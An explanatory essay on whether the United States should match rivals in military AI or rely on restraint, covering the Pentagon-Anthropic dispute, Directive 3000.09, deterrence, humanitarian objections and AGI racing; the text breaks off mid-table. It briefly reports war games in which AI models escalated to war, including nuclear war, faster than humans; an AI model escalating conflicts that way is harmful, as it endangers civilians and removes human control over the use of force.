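# Should the United States keep pace with rivals' and nonstate groups' military AI, or rely on restraint?

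## What keeping pace and restraint mean in military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does wartime work that once required a trained person, such as steering a drone, picking out a vehicle in hours of video or finding a way into an enemy's computer network. American defense thinkers disagree over how much of it their country should build. Some hold that the United States must field AI and robotic weapons at least as good as those of hostile states and armed groups, because an enemy who sees a gap will be tempted to exploit it. Others answer that building such weapons pushes rivals to build more and makes accidental war more likely, so holding back, alone or by agreement, is safer. A third group would compete within limits.

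This question became a practical one in 2026. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On June 5 Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. Three days later Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations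 Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill to write design and safety requirements for those weapons into law. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare.

### Three kinds of military AI

Robotic weapons, such as aerial drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats, are the most familiar kind of military AI. Most still depend on a radio link to a person. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* that a single small attack drone in Ukraine has a crew of three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. Jamming, distance or a hill can cut the link, and then most drones fall or drift off course. That is why militaries are interested in moving decisions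 onto the drone itself.

Some weapons have made such decisions for decades. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon advisers, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in defensive guns, both in the field since the 1980s, can detect an incoming threat and fire on it faster than any human could. They conclude that autonomy comes in degrees, so it is better to ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous.

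Software for targeting and command is less visible and possibly more important. The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which pools intelligence and helps staff find targets. Ukraine uses Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and now tracks drones, carries live video and distinguishes friendly from enemy forces. Horowitz and Kahn hold that such software is not a weapon, since people decide whether to act on its recommendations and then hand the target to whoever operates the weapon. Bondar and Mande want the legal definition of a weapon to cover it, because they expect it soon to choose targets and order strikes with no operator in between. The two pairs disagree less about Maven today than about how long people will remain between the software and the weapon.

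The remaining category is general models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their military uses are mainly cyber operations, planning and sifting intelligence. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that they currently add much inside a weapon, because a drone needs narrow, well-bounded software and a general model would require far more testing to show that the weapon works.

A country can lead in one of these categories and trail in another. Rules written for one may not cover the others at all, as is true of the Pentagon's rules.

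### Parity and superiority

Keeping pace means building and fielding AI and robotic capabilities at least equal to those of rivals. The aim can be parity, which is equality, or superiority, which is a lead. Two rivals can both have parity, but if each insists on superiority, at least one will always fall short and have a reason to build faster.

US policy aims for superiority. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of June 5, 2026, Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." The memorandum twice uses the term "overmatch," military jargon for a lead large enough to settle a fight.

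Officials and analysts mostly give reasons for seeking parity. In his memorandum, Trump justifies faster adoption partly by saying that competitors kept building and deploying while American bureaucracy dawdled. Pentagon officials have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Bondar and Mande argue for experimenting now "to keep pace" with Russia. Jacob Scott, an Army chaplain, described fear of an AI disadvantage as the force pushing the great powers into a race in the Army War College's journal *War Room*. If the problem is a rival's capability, matching it is enough, and none of these arguments shows why the United States would need a decisive lead.

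Moving from keeping pace to seeking a lead requires a further premise. Planners can reasonably add a margin because nobody knows exactly how good a rival's software is, but that supports a modest lead, not a decisive one. American forces would also fight far from home and might need better equipment just to match a rival. Bondar and Mande argue more boldly that whoever first builds the software for directing masses of drones will hold an advantage like that of the first nuclear power, which they say lasted a generation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, which weakens the precedent.

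Even an argument for parity depends on knowing what the rival has, and Bondar and Mande are inconsistent about this. They write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine." If the later statement is right, the United States has much more catching up to do.

A state does not always have to match a weapon with the same weapon. Jammers and interceptors may be a better response to drones than more drones. In its questions for Congress, the Congressional Research Service separates whether the country invests enough in "counter-autonomy" from whether to speed up autonomous weapons.

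### Four forms of restraint

Restraint means choosing not to build, field or use a capability that one could have. People who argue for or against it often mean different things by it.

The simplest form of restraint is not building a weapon. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the US government does not support. A state could also refuse to build such weapons even if others did. It would then be unable to keep pace in that category unless some other weapon did the same job.

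A state can instead build a weapon and limit its use. It might allow autonomous fire at missiles and vehicles but not at people, or only inside a marked area for a set time. Anthropic, a private company, set similar limits in its contract terms. It was willing to sell its models to the military, but not for two purposes. A state can limit use and still match its rivals' hardware, though an opponent may doubt that the limits will hold if a war starts badly.

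Under reciprocal restraint, one side holds back as long as the other does. The statement that rivals might "compel" the United States to build such weapons implies that the pressure would go away if rivals refrained. No American official has explicitly offered that bargain, however, and the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed whether it already has such weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty body that decides by consensus. Horowitz and Kahn note that its expert group in Geneva only recently agreed on how to characterize these weapons and still has not defined them.

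The last form is restraint in how a state uses its lead. A state could race ahead, win, and pledge not to exploit the result, for instance by promising not to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them. This matters most for the most capable general models, which some people expect to give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Such a pledge would not require the state to give up any capability, but rivals would have to believe it when they could no longer enforce it.

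So restraint rules out keeping pace only when it means refusing to build military AI. A country can practice the other forms of restraint while maintaining a strong arsenal, and much of the disagreement is about whether they would make a meaningful difference in that case.

### Deterrence and its hazards

The case for keeping pace rests on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack before it comes. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, a rival has little reason to send drones against a fleet that can shoot them all down. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation whether or not the attack succeeds, so the defender must be able to reach something the attacker values. Scott lists three ingredients of effective deterrence: the means to strike back, the will to use them, and clear communication of that will. Communication is harder with AI because a state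 can parade its missiles, but showing a rival how good its targeting software is may teach the rival how to beat it.

The case for restraint starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a country buys a hundred thousand attack drones to defend an island. Its neighbor sees that the drones could also hit its ports, and buys its own. Both countries are now worse off, even though neither wanted a war.

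When such responses reinforce each other, they can become an arms race, in which rivals build up their militaries competitively and unusually fast, each because the other is doing so. Two countries that modernize at the same time for separate reasons are not in an arms race, even if their budgets make it look that way.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A government escalates deliberately when it bombs a capital to force a surrender. Escalation can also be accidental, as when an automated battery fires on a patrol aircraft it has misidentified as an attacker and the other side retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Advocates of restraint worry about fast autonomous systems mostly because they could cause accidental escalation.

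### What US policy says

The official documents of the past year and a half lean heavily toward speed. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, quotes two of them in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI if the country is to maintain "its global military preeminence," as Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and predicts that AI will redefine the character of military affairs within a decade. Preeminence is superiority under another name. (Steckler himself finds that practice lags well behind these documents.)

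Hegseth wants to carry out the policy through a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a military service. It would bring together the drone programs now scattered among the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines. The command does not exist yet, and one of this rank needs authorization from Congress, though a Pentagon memo of November 30 keeps open the option of the secretary delegating existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Vincent (2026) revealed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the same memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial capability. Before the command was announced, roughly $54 billion had already been requested in fiscal year 2027 funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a smaller office set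 up in late 2025 with $225 million.

One document, Directive 3000.09, slows all this down. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and updated it on January 25, 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports have often claimed it does, and the Congressional Research Service has corrected them. Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office when the 2023 version came out, told reporters then that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2023 text also contains no prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons against human targets, although Scott's essay says the Pentagon does not authorize them.

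The directive imposes a review procedure on autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar trio must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, that realistic testing backs it up, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Several categories are exempt from this senior review, mainly semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. A weapon meant to select people as targets is not exempt, but it is allowed if the officials approve it. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review.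 The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or mines.

The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander who assesses the area and decides to release a weapon that then operates by itself meets this requirement, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in March. A human does not have to approve each shot, though many people read the phrase that way. The directive is therefore a mild unilateral limit on how the United States builds and uses these weapons, and the executive branch can loosen it by itself.

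The Pentagon may already have revised its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum gave it 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered a new review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June to warn against any revision that sped up fielding by reducing testing or the room for human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter wording within the existing framework. No newer version has been confirmed since. The secretary must by law notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change.

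### The jammed drone

A common case from the Ukrainian front shows where the definitions matter. An operator flies a drone toward a road, sees a truck on the screen and marks it. When the drone is a kilometer from the truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and nobody can call off the attack after that. Onboard software keeps the truck in view, steers the drone toward it and detonates the explosive.

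Under the 2023 directive, this drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target and the software only homed in on it. It needs ordinary testing and legal review but no senior approval. The same rules would apply if the operator had marked one column of tanks and let the software hit any tank in it, because under the Pentagon's glossary a specific formation counts as a target that a person has selected.

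If the truck disappears under some trees and the software looks for another truck of the same model, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. The software has selected the target itself, because under the glossary a mere type of vehicle is not a "specific target group." The drone would need senior approval even if that search mode were normally switched off, since the exemption covers only weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation. If the software cannot finish the attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it has to break off or ask the operator for instructions, and if the radio is jammed, it can only break off.

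If a treaty against autonomous weapons used the Pentagon's definition, it would therefore cover only the second drone. Yet both drones could have the same airframe, camera and explosive, and differ only in what their code does after the drone loses sight of the truck.

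## The case for keeping pace

The classic official statement of the argument comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan panel that Congress created to advise on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, published with the commission's final report in March 2021, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the military and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. As Klare (2021) pointed out in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission's backers had treated it from the start as a way to secure American leadership. It was therefore never likely to recommend staying out of the competition.

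Three years later Schmidt repeated the warning with Mark Milley, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) argued that American jets, ships and tanks could not withstand a drone onslaught and that the Pentagon was moving too slowly to fix this. Schmidt discloses in the article that he has long invested in defense technology companies, so he could profit from some of the purchases they recommend.

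No single writer sets out the whole argument in order, but the same five claims recur from the commission's report to the speeches of this autumn:

1. AI and robotics bring large advantages in speed, numbers and precision.
2. Rivals and armed groups will acquire them whatever Washington does.
3. A state without them cannot deter by denial and gets worse terms in a dispute.
4. Nobody can verify a ban, so a country that kept one would be disarming alone.
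5. Falling behind costs more than competing.

### Speed and numbers

To hit a target today, a military usually passes sensor data through a series of people to a weapon. In *AI and Warfare*, NSCAI predicted that AI would speed up this process by automating some of the middle stages and connecting many sensors to many weapons at once. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in September that advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

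The advantage in numbers comes from low prices. A simple attack drone can cost $500, and Milley and Schmidt write that ten of them, $5,000 worth, can immobilize a $10 million Russian tank. Defense can also cost far more than attack. By their figures, Iran spent at most $100 million on its drone and missile strike against Israel in April 2024, while Israel and the United States spent more than $2 billion to intercept it.

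These numbers may not carry over to a war with China. Ukraine's drones fly short distances over land, and a $500 drone cannot cross the Taiwan Strait. Milley and Schmidt themselves say that Taiwan would need aerial drones with much longer range, underwater drones and mobile sea mines, all of which would cost more. An advantage can also vanish once the enemy finds a countermeasure. Hegseth conceded much of this when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. He said the lesson of Ukraine is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a military needs a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

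Supporters of keeping pace reply that a military learns to adapt only by building and using these weapons. That seems right, but it is a better reason to buy small batches and update them often than to build large stockpiles. Milley and Schmidt draw a similar conclusion and want to replace the Pentagon's ten-year purchasing cycles with shorter contracts.

Two armies can both have plenty of cheap drones, which is a reason for parity, but only one can decide first. If Caine is right that the faster side wins, both will want superiority rather than parity. A small lead in speed may no longer matter, though, once both sides' software is faster than any human.

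### Whether precision spares civilians

Supporters also make a humanitarian case. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* called misidentified targets the leading cause of inadvertent attacks in combat and argued that better target recognition could save civilians. The commission also warned that if a human had to approve every step of an attack, commanders might switch to less precise, unguided weapons. According to Dastin and Dave's *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (2021), Work expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people and called exploring them a "moral imperative."

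Milley and Schmidt share the hope that war will become less deadly, since precise weapons could replace some indiscriminate bombing and shelling. But they write that civilian casualty rates in Gaza and Ukraine give little sign of this so far. One of their examples is Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants before bombing their homes. They cite a report in +972 Magazine that people spent about 20 seconds authorizing each attack.

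Lavender illustrates a gap in the argument. Software that makes each strike more accurate can also make strikes much easier to order. If it halves the civilians killed per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

A defender of the commission would say that commanders decide how many strikes to order and what risk to civilians they will accept, so they are at fault. The commission did attach conditions: a human must authorize the weapon's use, and engineers must design and test it properly. It was confident that the Pentagon's existing procedures would ensure both.

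That confidence is harder to share now. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The AI strategy that Hegseth signed for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, calls for removing "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not in statute.

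If precise weapons save civilians, that is mainly an argument against a total ban. It gives the United States little reason to keep pace with rivals, because a country with no rivals would have the same reason to want these weapons.

### Whether others will build them anyway

Schmidt and Work described AI as "dual-use, often open-source, and diffusing rapidly," and predicted that criminals and terrorists would pair it with commercial drones. Milley and Schmidt noted that many armed groups already use drones, though not always AI. The Islamic State dropped small munitions from cheap drones around Raqqa and Mosul in 2016. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones and, by Milley and Schmidt's account, tripled the cost of shipping from Asia to Europe. Among states, the commission singled out China for exporting armed drones with autonomous functions.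 The maker of one, the Blowfish A3, advertises that it can carry out lethal strikes by itself.

This evidence shows that others are building these weapons while the United States builds them too, but not what they would do if the United States held back. The claim that they will build them "whatever Washington does" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The American government does not fully believe that claim. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If export controls can slow China down, what China can build depends partly on American policy.

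The claim holds up much better for armed groups. A militia that straps a grenade to a hobby drone is not reacting to Pentagon policy and would not stop if the policy changed. The commission thought regulation would do little against makeshift weapons built from commercial parts, but it recommended research on locks that would keep unauthorized users from operating or reprogramming sophisticated weapons.

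If the technology does spread quickly, the United States has a reason to keep up, but it will struggle to stay ahead because rivals can soon copy whatever it invents. It is therefore odd for officials to warn of unstoppable spread and also promise, as Hegseth did in September, "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come." His department's strategy partly addresses this problem by proposing to build on assets that are harder to copy than software, including computing power, private capital and data from two decades of military operations. Supporters of aiming for superiority would have to show that these assets matter more than the software rivals can copy.

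### Deterrence and worse terms

In 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, imagined a war in which the enemy had "the machines and the algorithms" and the United States had only people. He said the United States would run "an unacceptably high risk of losing," according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech*. Milley and Schmidt argue that hostile states and groups with better technology will become more willing to attack. A gap could also hurt the United States without an attack, because a government that expects to lose a war has to concede more to avoid one.

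In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), Steven Sacks, a Marine Corps reserve captain, gives an example of how autonomous weapons might deter an enemy. A defender blockades a stretch of sea with uncrewed weapons that fire on any foreign vessel that comes too close, and an enemy fleet with human crews approaches. The outcome depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the enemy knows that they do.

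If the weapons work and the enemy believes they do, the blockade is a tripwire. The enemy knows that crossing the line means a fight and that no officer on the other side will lose his nerve, so it has good reason to turn back. If the weapons work but the enemy doubts it, its fleet may sail on and start a battle that better communication would have prevented. If the weapons are unreliable but the enemy believes they work, the defender is bluffing successfully. If the weapons are unreliable and the enemy has no clear idea what they will do, both sides are guessing. Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable of the four.

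But it requires predictable weapons, and Sacks concedes that machine-learning systems often behave unpredictably outside their training conditions. He also worries that leaders will start fights more readily when they risk fewer of their own people.

Needing to stop a rival's drones does not mean the United States needs as many drones as the rival has. Twice as many American attack drones would not have reduced the $2 billion cost of stopping Iran's strike, but cheap interceptors might have. Those interceptors need AI too, because a human crew cannot aim at hundreds of incoming objects at once. The case for building military AI therefore still holds, but the standard becomes being able to defeat the rival's arsenal rather than matching it.

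So deterrence by denial supports something like parity, and sometimes less. The best argument for superiority here is that the United States made many of its promises to defend distant allies while it had better military technology than every potential adversary, and parity might not be enough to honor them. It has held that advantage since the end of the Cold War, according to NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*. Parity therefore looks like a loss to Washington. Beijing can make the same argument in reverse, since American superiority gives China the worse terms.

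### A ban nobody can check

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons mainly because it saw no way to enforce one. A weapon's autonomy can lie entirely in its code, so inspectors would need access to that code at short notice, and no military is likely to let foreigners read it. Commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones," the commission judged, while the United States and its allies would feel bound by theirs. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution and Robert Karlen argued in The National Interest's *America Can't Afford to Lose the Artificial Intelligence War* that an unverifiable ban could amount to unilateral disarmament. They compared it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and said it was fortunate that the United States had kept its own and could use them to deter North Korea.

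The comparison is weaker than it looks. A country that gave up autonomous weapons would still have its missiles, aircraft and nuclear arsenal, and could use them to deter a cheater. Losing one kind of weapon might matter a great deal in a particular battle, but the country would not be disarmed. And although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed with North Korea, the great majority of its members have never built a nuclear bomb.

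The commission also undercut its own position by implying that an agreement can be worth having without inspections. It urged the United States, Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, while admitting that nobody could verify the pledge. It thought the pledge could still help, because a country that believes its rivals are not automating their nuclear launches has less reason to automate its own.

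The nuclear pledge and a ban on autonomous weapons differ in what a cheater could gain. The pledge matched existing American policy, so the United States would have given up nothing by making it. A ban on autonomous weapons could do the country serious harm if China secretly broke it and then attacked Taiwan. Verification matters more when being deceived would do more harm, and on that reading the commission was consistent. It also left room for limits on particular technologies once someone finds a way to check them. The objection to an unverifiable ban is therefore sound, but it doesn't apply to agreements that would do little harm if broken. It also doesn't support seeking superiority, since a country can refuse to disarm without trying to get ahead.

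### The cost of falling behind

Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald, two Army captains, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking." They meant that a military waiting for perfect AI avoids some accidents now but later faces a China with far better weapons. Under Hegseth's strategy, the department must likewise treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend.

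Milley and Schmidt's historical example is the Second World War. All the advanced countries had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany combined them best and overran most of Europe in 18 months. The Allies caught up and narrowly won. The example shows how damaging a gap can be, but also that a country with deep industrial resources can recover from one. Germany's lead lay more in organization than in technology.

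Neither Hegseth nor the two captains estimate how likely each disaster is, so their comparison is a judgment. Competing could also do enormous harm. The commission warned that AI weapons might fail or misread signals and start an unintended escalation, and that competition would push states to field untested systems. Milley and Schmidt cite war games in which AI models escalated to war, including nuclear war, more abruptly than human players did. Smith and MacDonald call premature adoption an equally dangerous threat to American values.

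The commission recommended competing carefully, with rigorous testing at home and talks with Russia and China about the risks. That is reasonable if the government follows it. Hegseth's strategy keeps the urgency but drops much of the caution, so someone could accept the commission's argument and still oppose the current policy.

The fear of falling behind justifies keeping up. The case for superiority also depends on the claim that moving from equal to ahead makes a country safer overall, even after rivals respond. Bessent came close to making that claim in November, when he said that American labs must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This makes some sense for cyber defense, because a defender with the better model can find and repair a flaw in its software before an attacker notices it. If the models are equal, the attacker may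 well find the flaw first. But the lead protects a hospital or a power company only if the repair arrives in time, and the advantage does not obviously extend to drones or missiles. Bessent also saw no conflict between keeping the lead and restraining how military AI is used. In the same interview, he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

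### Why a faster race might be safer

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. By AGI, she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Her argument gives countries a reason to move quickly that does not depend on beating anyone.

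Kreps's reasoning starts from the security dilemma. States that cannot tell what a rival's new capability is for tend to assume the worst, so they build more and may be tempted to strike early. Judging a rival is harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because there are no missiles to count and progress is hidden in code and data. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty is the danger, a shorter period of it should be safer.

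She adds that AGI could calm crises once it exists. A government considering a blockade could simulate how the other side would interpret it, and if rivals used similar simulations, their expectations might start to converge. She proposes separate national and commercial systems that share some standards, since she considers a single system under the United Nations implausible.

Kreps makes two important assumptions. The first is moderate transparency, meaning that governments can see test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress even if the code stays secret. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection that unbridled competition invites disaster, expected systems that meet almost any reasonable definition of AGI for computer-based work by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be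 short anyway, and racing would shorten it only slightly while still leading companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

The Cold War example also only partly supports Kreps's conclusion. Both superpowers kept building weapons after 1962, but reconnaissance satellites let each count the other's missiles, and a hotline let their leaders talk. Better information provided much of the stability that Kreps hopes will come from speed.

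Kreps recognizes that transparency is the hard part. She describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that reveals its progress loses out if its rival hides its own, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. She proposes small steps that outsiders can check, for instance by tracking computing power and energy use. Such tracking could work for the largest data centers, but it would reveal much less about what a military does with a finished model.

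Her argument offers little support for seeking superiority. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for the winner, and the openness she asks for would help rivals catch up. Hegseth's strategy adopts the speed but leaves out most of the openness. It orders the department to accelerate further projects that it describes only in classified annexes.

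## The case for restraint

Advocates of American restraint on military AI have different worries. Humanitarian campaigners want a treaty to stop machines from choosing whom to kill. Scholars of strategy fear that new American weapons will lead rivals to build their own and leave everyone in more danger. A newer group worries more about a race to build the most capable general AI than about drones. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

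### Machines that choose whom to kill

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains in a position paper that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot tell in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). This is because the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The operator of the jammed drone faces the same uncertainty once the software loses the marked truck and looks for another.

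This matters legally because the laws of war bind people rather than weapons. Someone has to judge whether a target is military and whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians, and the answers can change after launch. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, gave the example of injured soldiers, whom the law protects once they are out of the fight. If no human is there to see that they are hurt, the software has to detect it. Software may become able to do so, and this objection will weaken if it does.

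Campaigners also ask who would answer for a mistake. Human Rights Watch (2025) says that if an autonomous weapon killed a family, prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he could not understand, and it would be hard to hold its programmers liable in civil court. Criminal law mostly punishes harm that people intended or knowingly risked. A defender of these weapons can reply that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon has knowingly taken a risk. That seems right if the weapon was obviously not ready, but less convincing if it passed every test and then failed. An ordinary missile with a hidden defect raises the same problem, however.

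The moral objection applies even to weapons that make no mistakes. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in November that machines must never have the power to decide whether a person lives, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). The ICRC argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that handing over such decisions diminishes the user's moral agency and the victim's dignity. People who believe this would object even to the weapons Robert Work hoped for, which would make fewer errors than soldiers.

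It isn't obvious that respecting human dignity requires a person to make the final decision to attack. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates also kills people it has never seen. Perhaps the difference is that someone chose to shell that place at that moment, whereas nobody chose the particular person an autonomous weapon attacks. This distinction won't persuade anyone who cares mainly about the number of deaths if the weapon does spare civilians.

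The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulate the rest, according to Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The regulations could limit where and for how long a weapon operates, what it may strike and how much force it uses, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains. This August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's current president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their joint call for a binding treaty and warned that the world is "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans by themselves.

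To follow this advice, Washington would have to back a treaty and rule out building weapons that select people as targets, an option the Pentagon's 2023 directive preserves. It could keep its automated missile defenses and, within limits, drones that hunt vehicles. Türk might allow less, because he wants to prohibit weapons that target people "by design or in practice," which could include drones that attack crewed vehicles such as tanks.

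Human Rights Watch thinks the Pentagon is moving away from restraint. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it wrote that the January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That claim seems too strong, because the requirement comes from the 2023 directive, which was still in force months later.

A rival may refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and cheat. Campaigners mostly ask for rules that bind everyone, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows that many governments agree. But if it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, it is wrong whatever China does, just as torture is wrong against an enemy who tortures. The moral objection therefore implies unilateral restraint. The legal objections are less absolute, because better software or clearer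 rules about responsibility could meet them.

### How building can backfire

Strategists can favor restraint because they worry about how a rival will respond, even if they don't think autonomous weapons are wrong. The most serious case concerns nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AI could undermine that ability. It could help intelligence agencies find missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could quickly destroy command posts.

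Suppose the United States builds such tools only to limit the damage if China attacks first. Chinese planners conclude that their weapons might not survive an American first strike, so they build more warheads and prepare to launch them at shorter notice. Americans then face a larger arsenal and a more nervous opponent, and an ambiguous warning becomes more dangerous. This could happen even if the tools don't work, as long as China believes they do.

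Governments may also misjudge how strong a rival's AI is, the danger that concerns Kreps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that two governments could each go to war expecting to win. One might not know that hackers had already compromised its networks. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to discover such errors in a crisis.

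James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that any AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the defender has too many countermeasures, including decoys and random movement, and that the attacker could never realistically test its plan. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons.

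Another reply is that rivals often build weapons for reasons of their own. Russia builds drones because it is fighting Ukraine, and it would keep building them even if the Pentagon stopped. The strategists' argument is therefore weak for battlefield drones. It is much stronger for systems that threaten a rival's nuclear forces, since few governments would ignore such a threat.

On this view, Washington should buy interceptors and other defenses, avoid tools for hunting nuclear forces, and let only humans decide to launch nuclear weapons. Avoiding the hunting tools is the hardest of the three, because a sensor network that protects a convoy by finding attack submarines may also find the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles.

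### Racing to general AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They say a country is racing to AGI if its main aim in developing AI is to reach AGI first. Supporters of racing believe that AGI could come soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a hostile owner would be a disaster for everyone else, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum initially grant all four claims.

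They present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. These are the payoffs for the United States, with higher numbers being better:

| | China holds back | China races |
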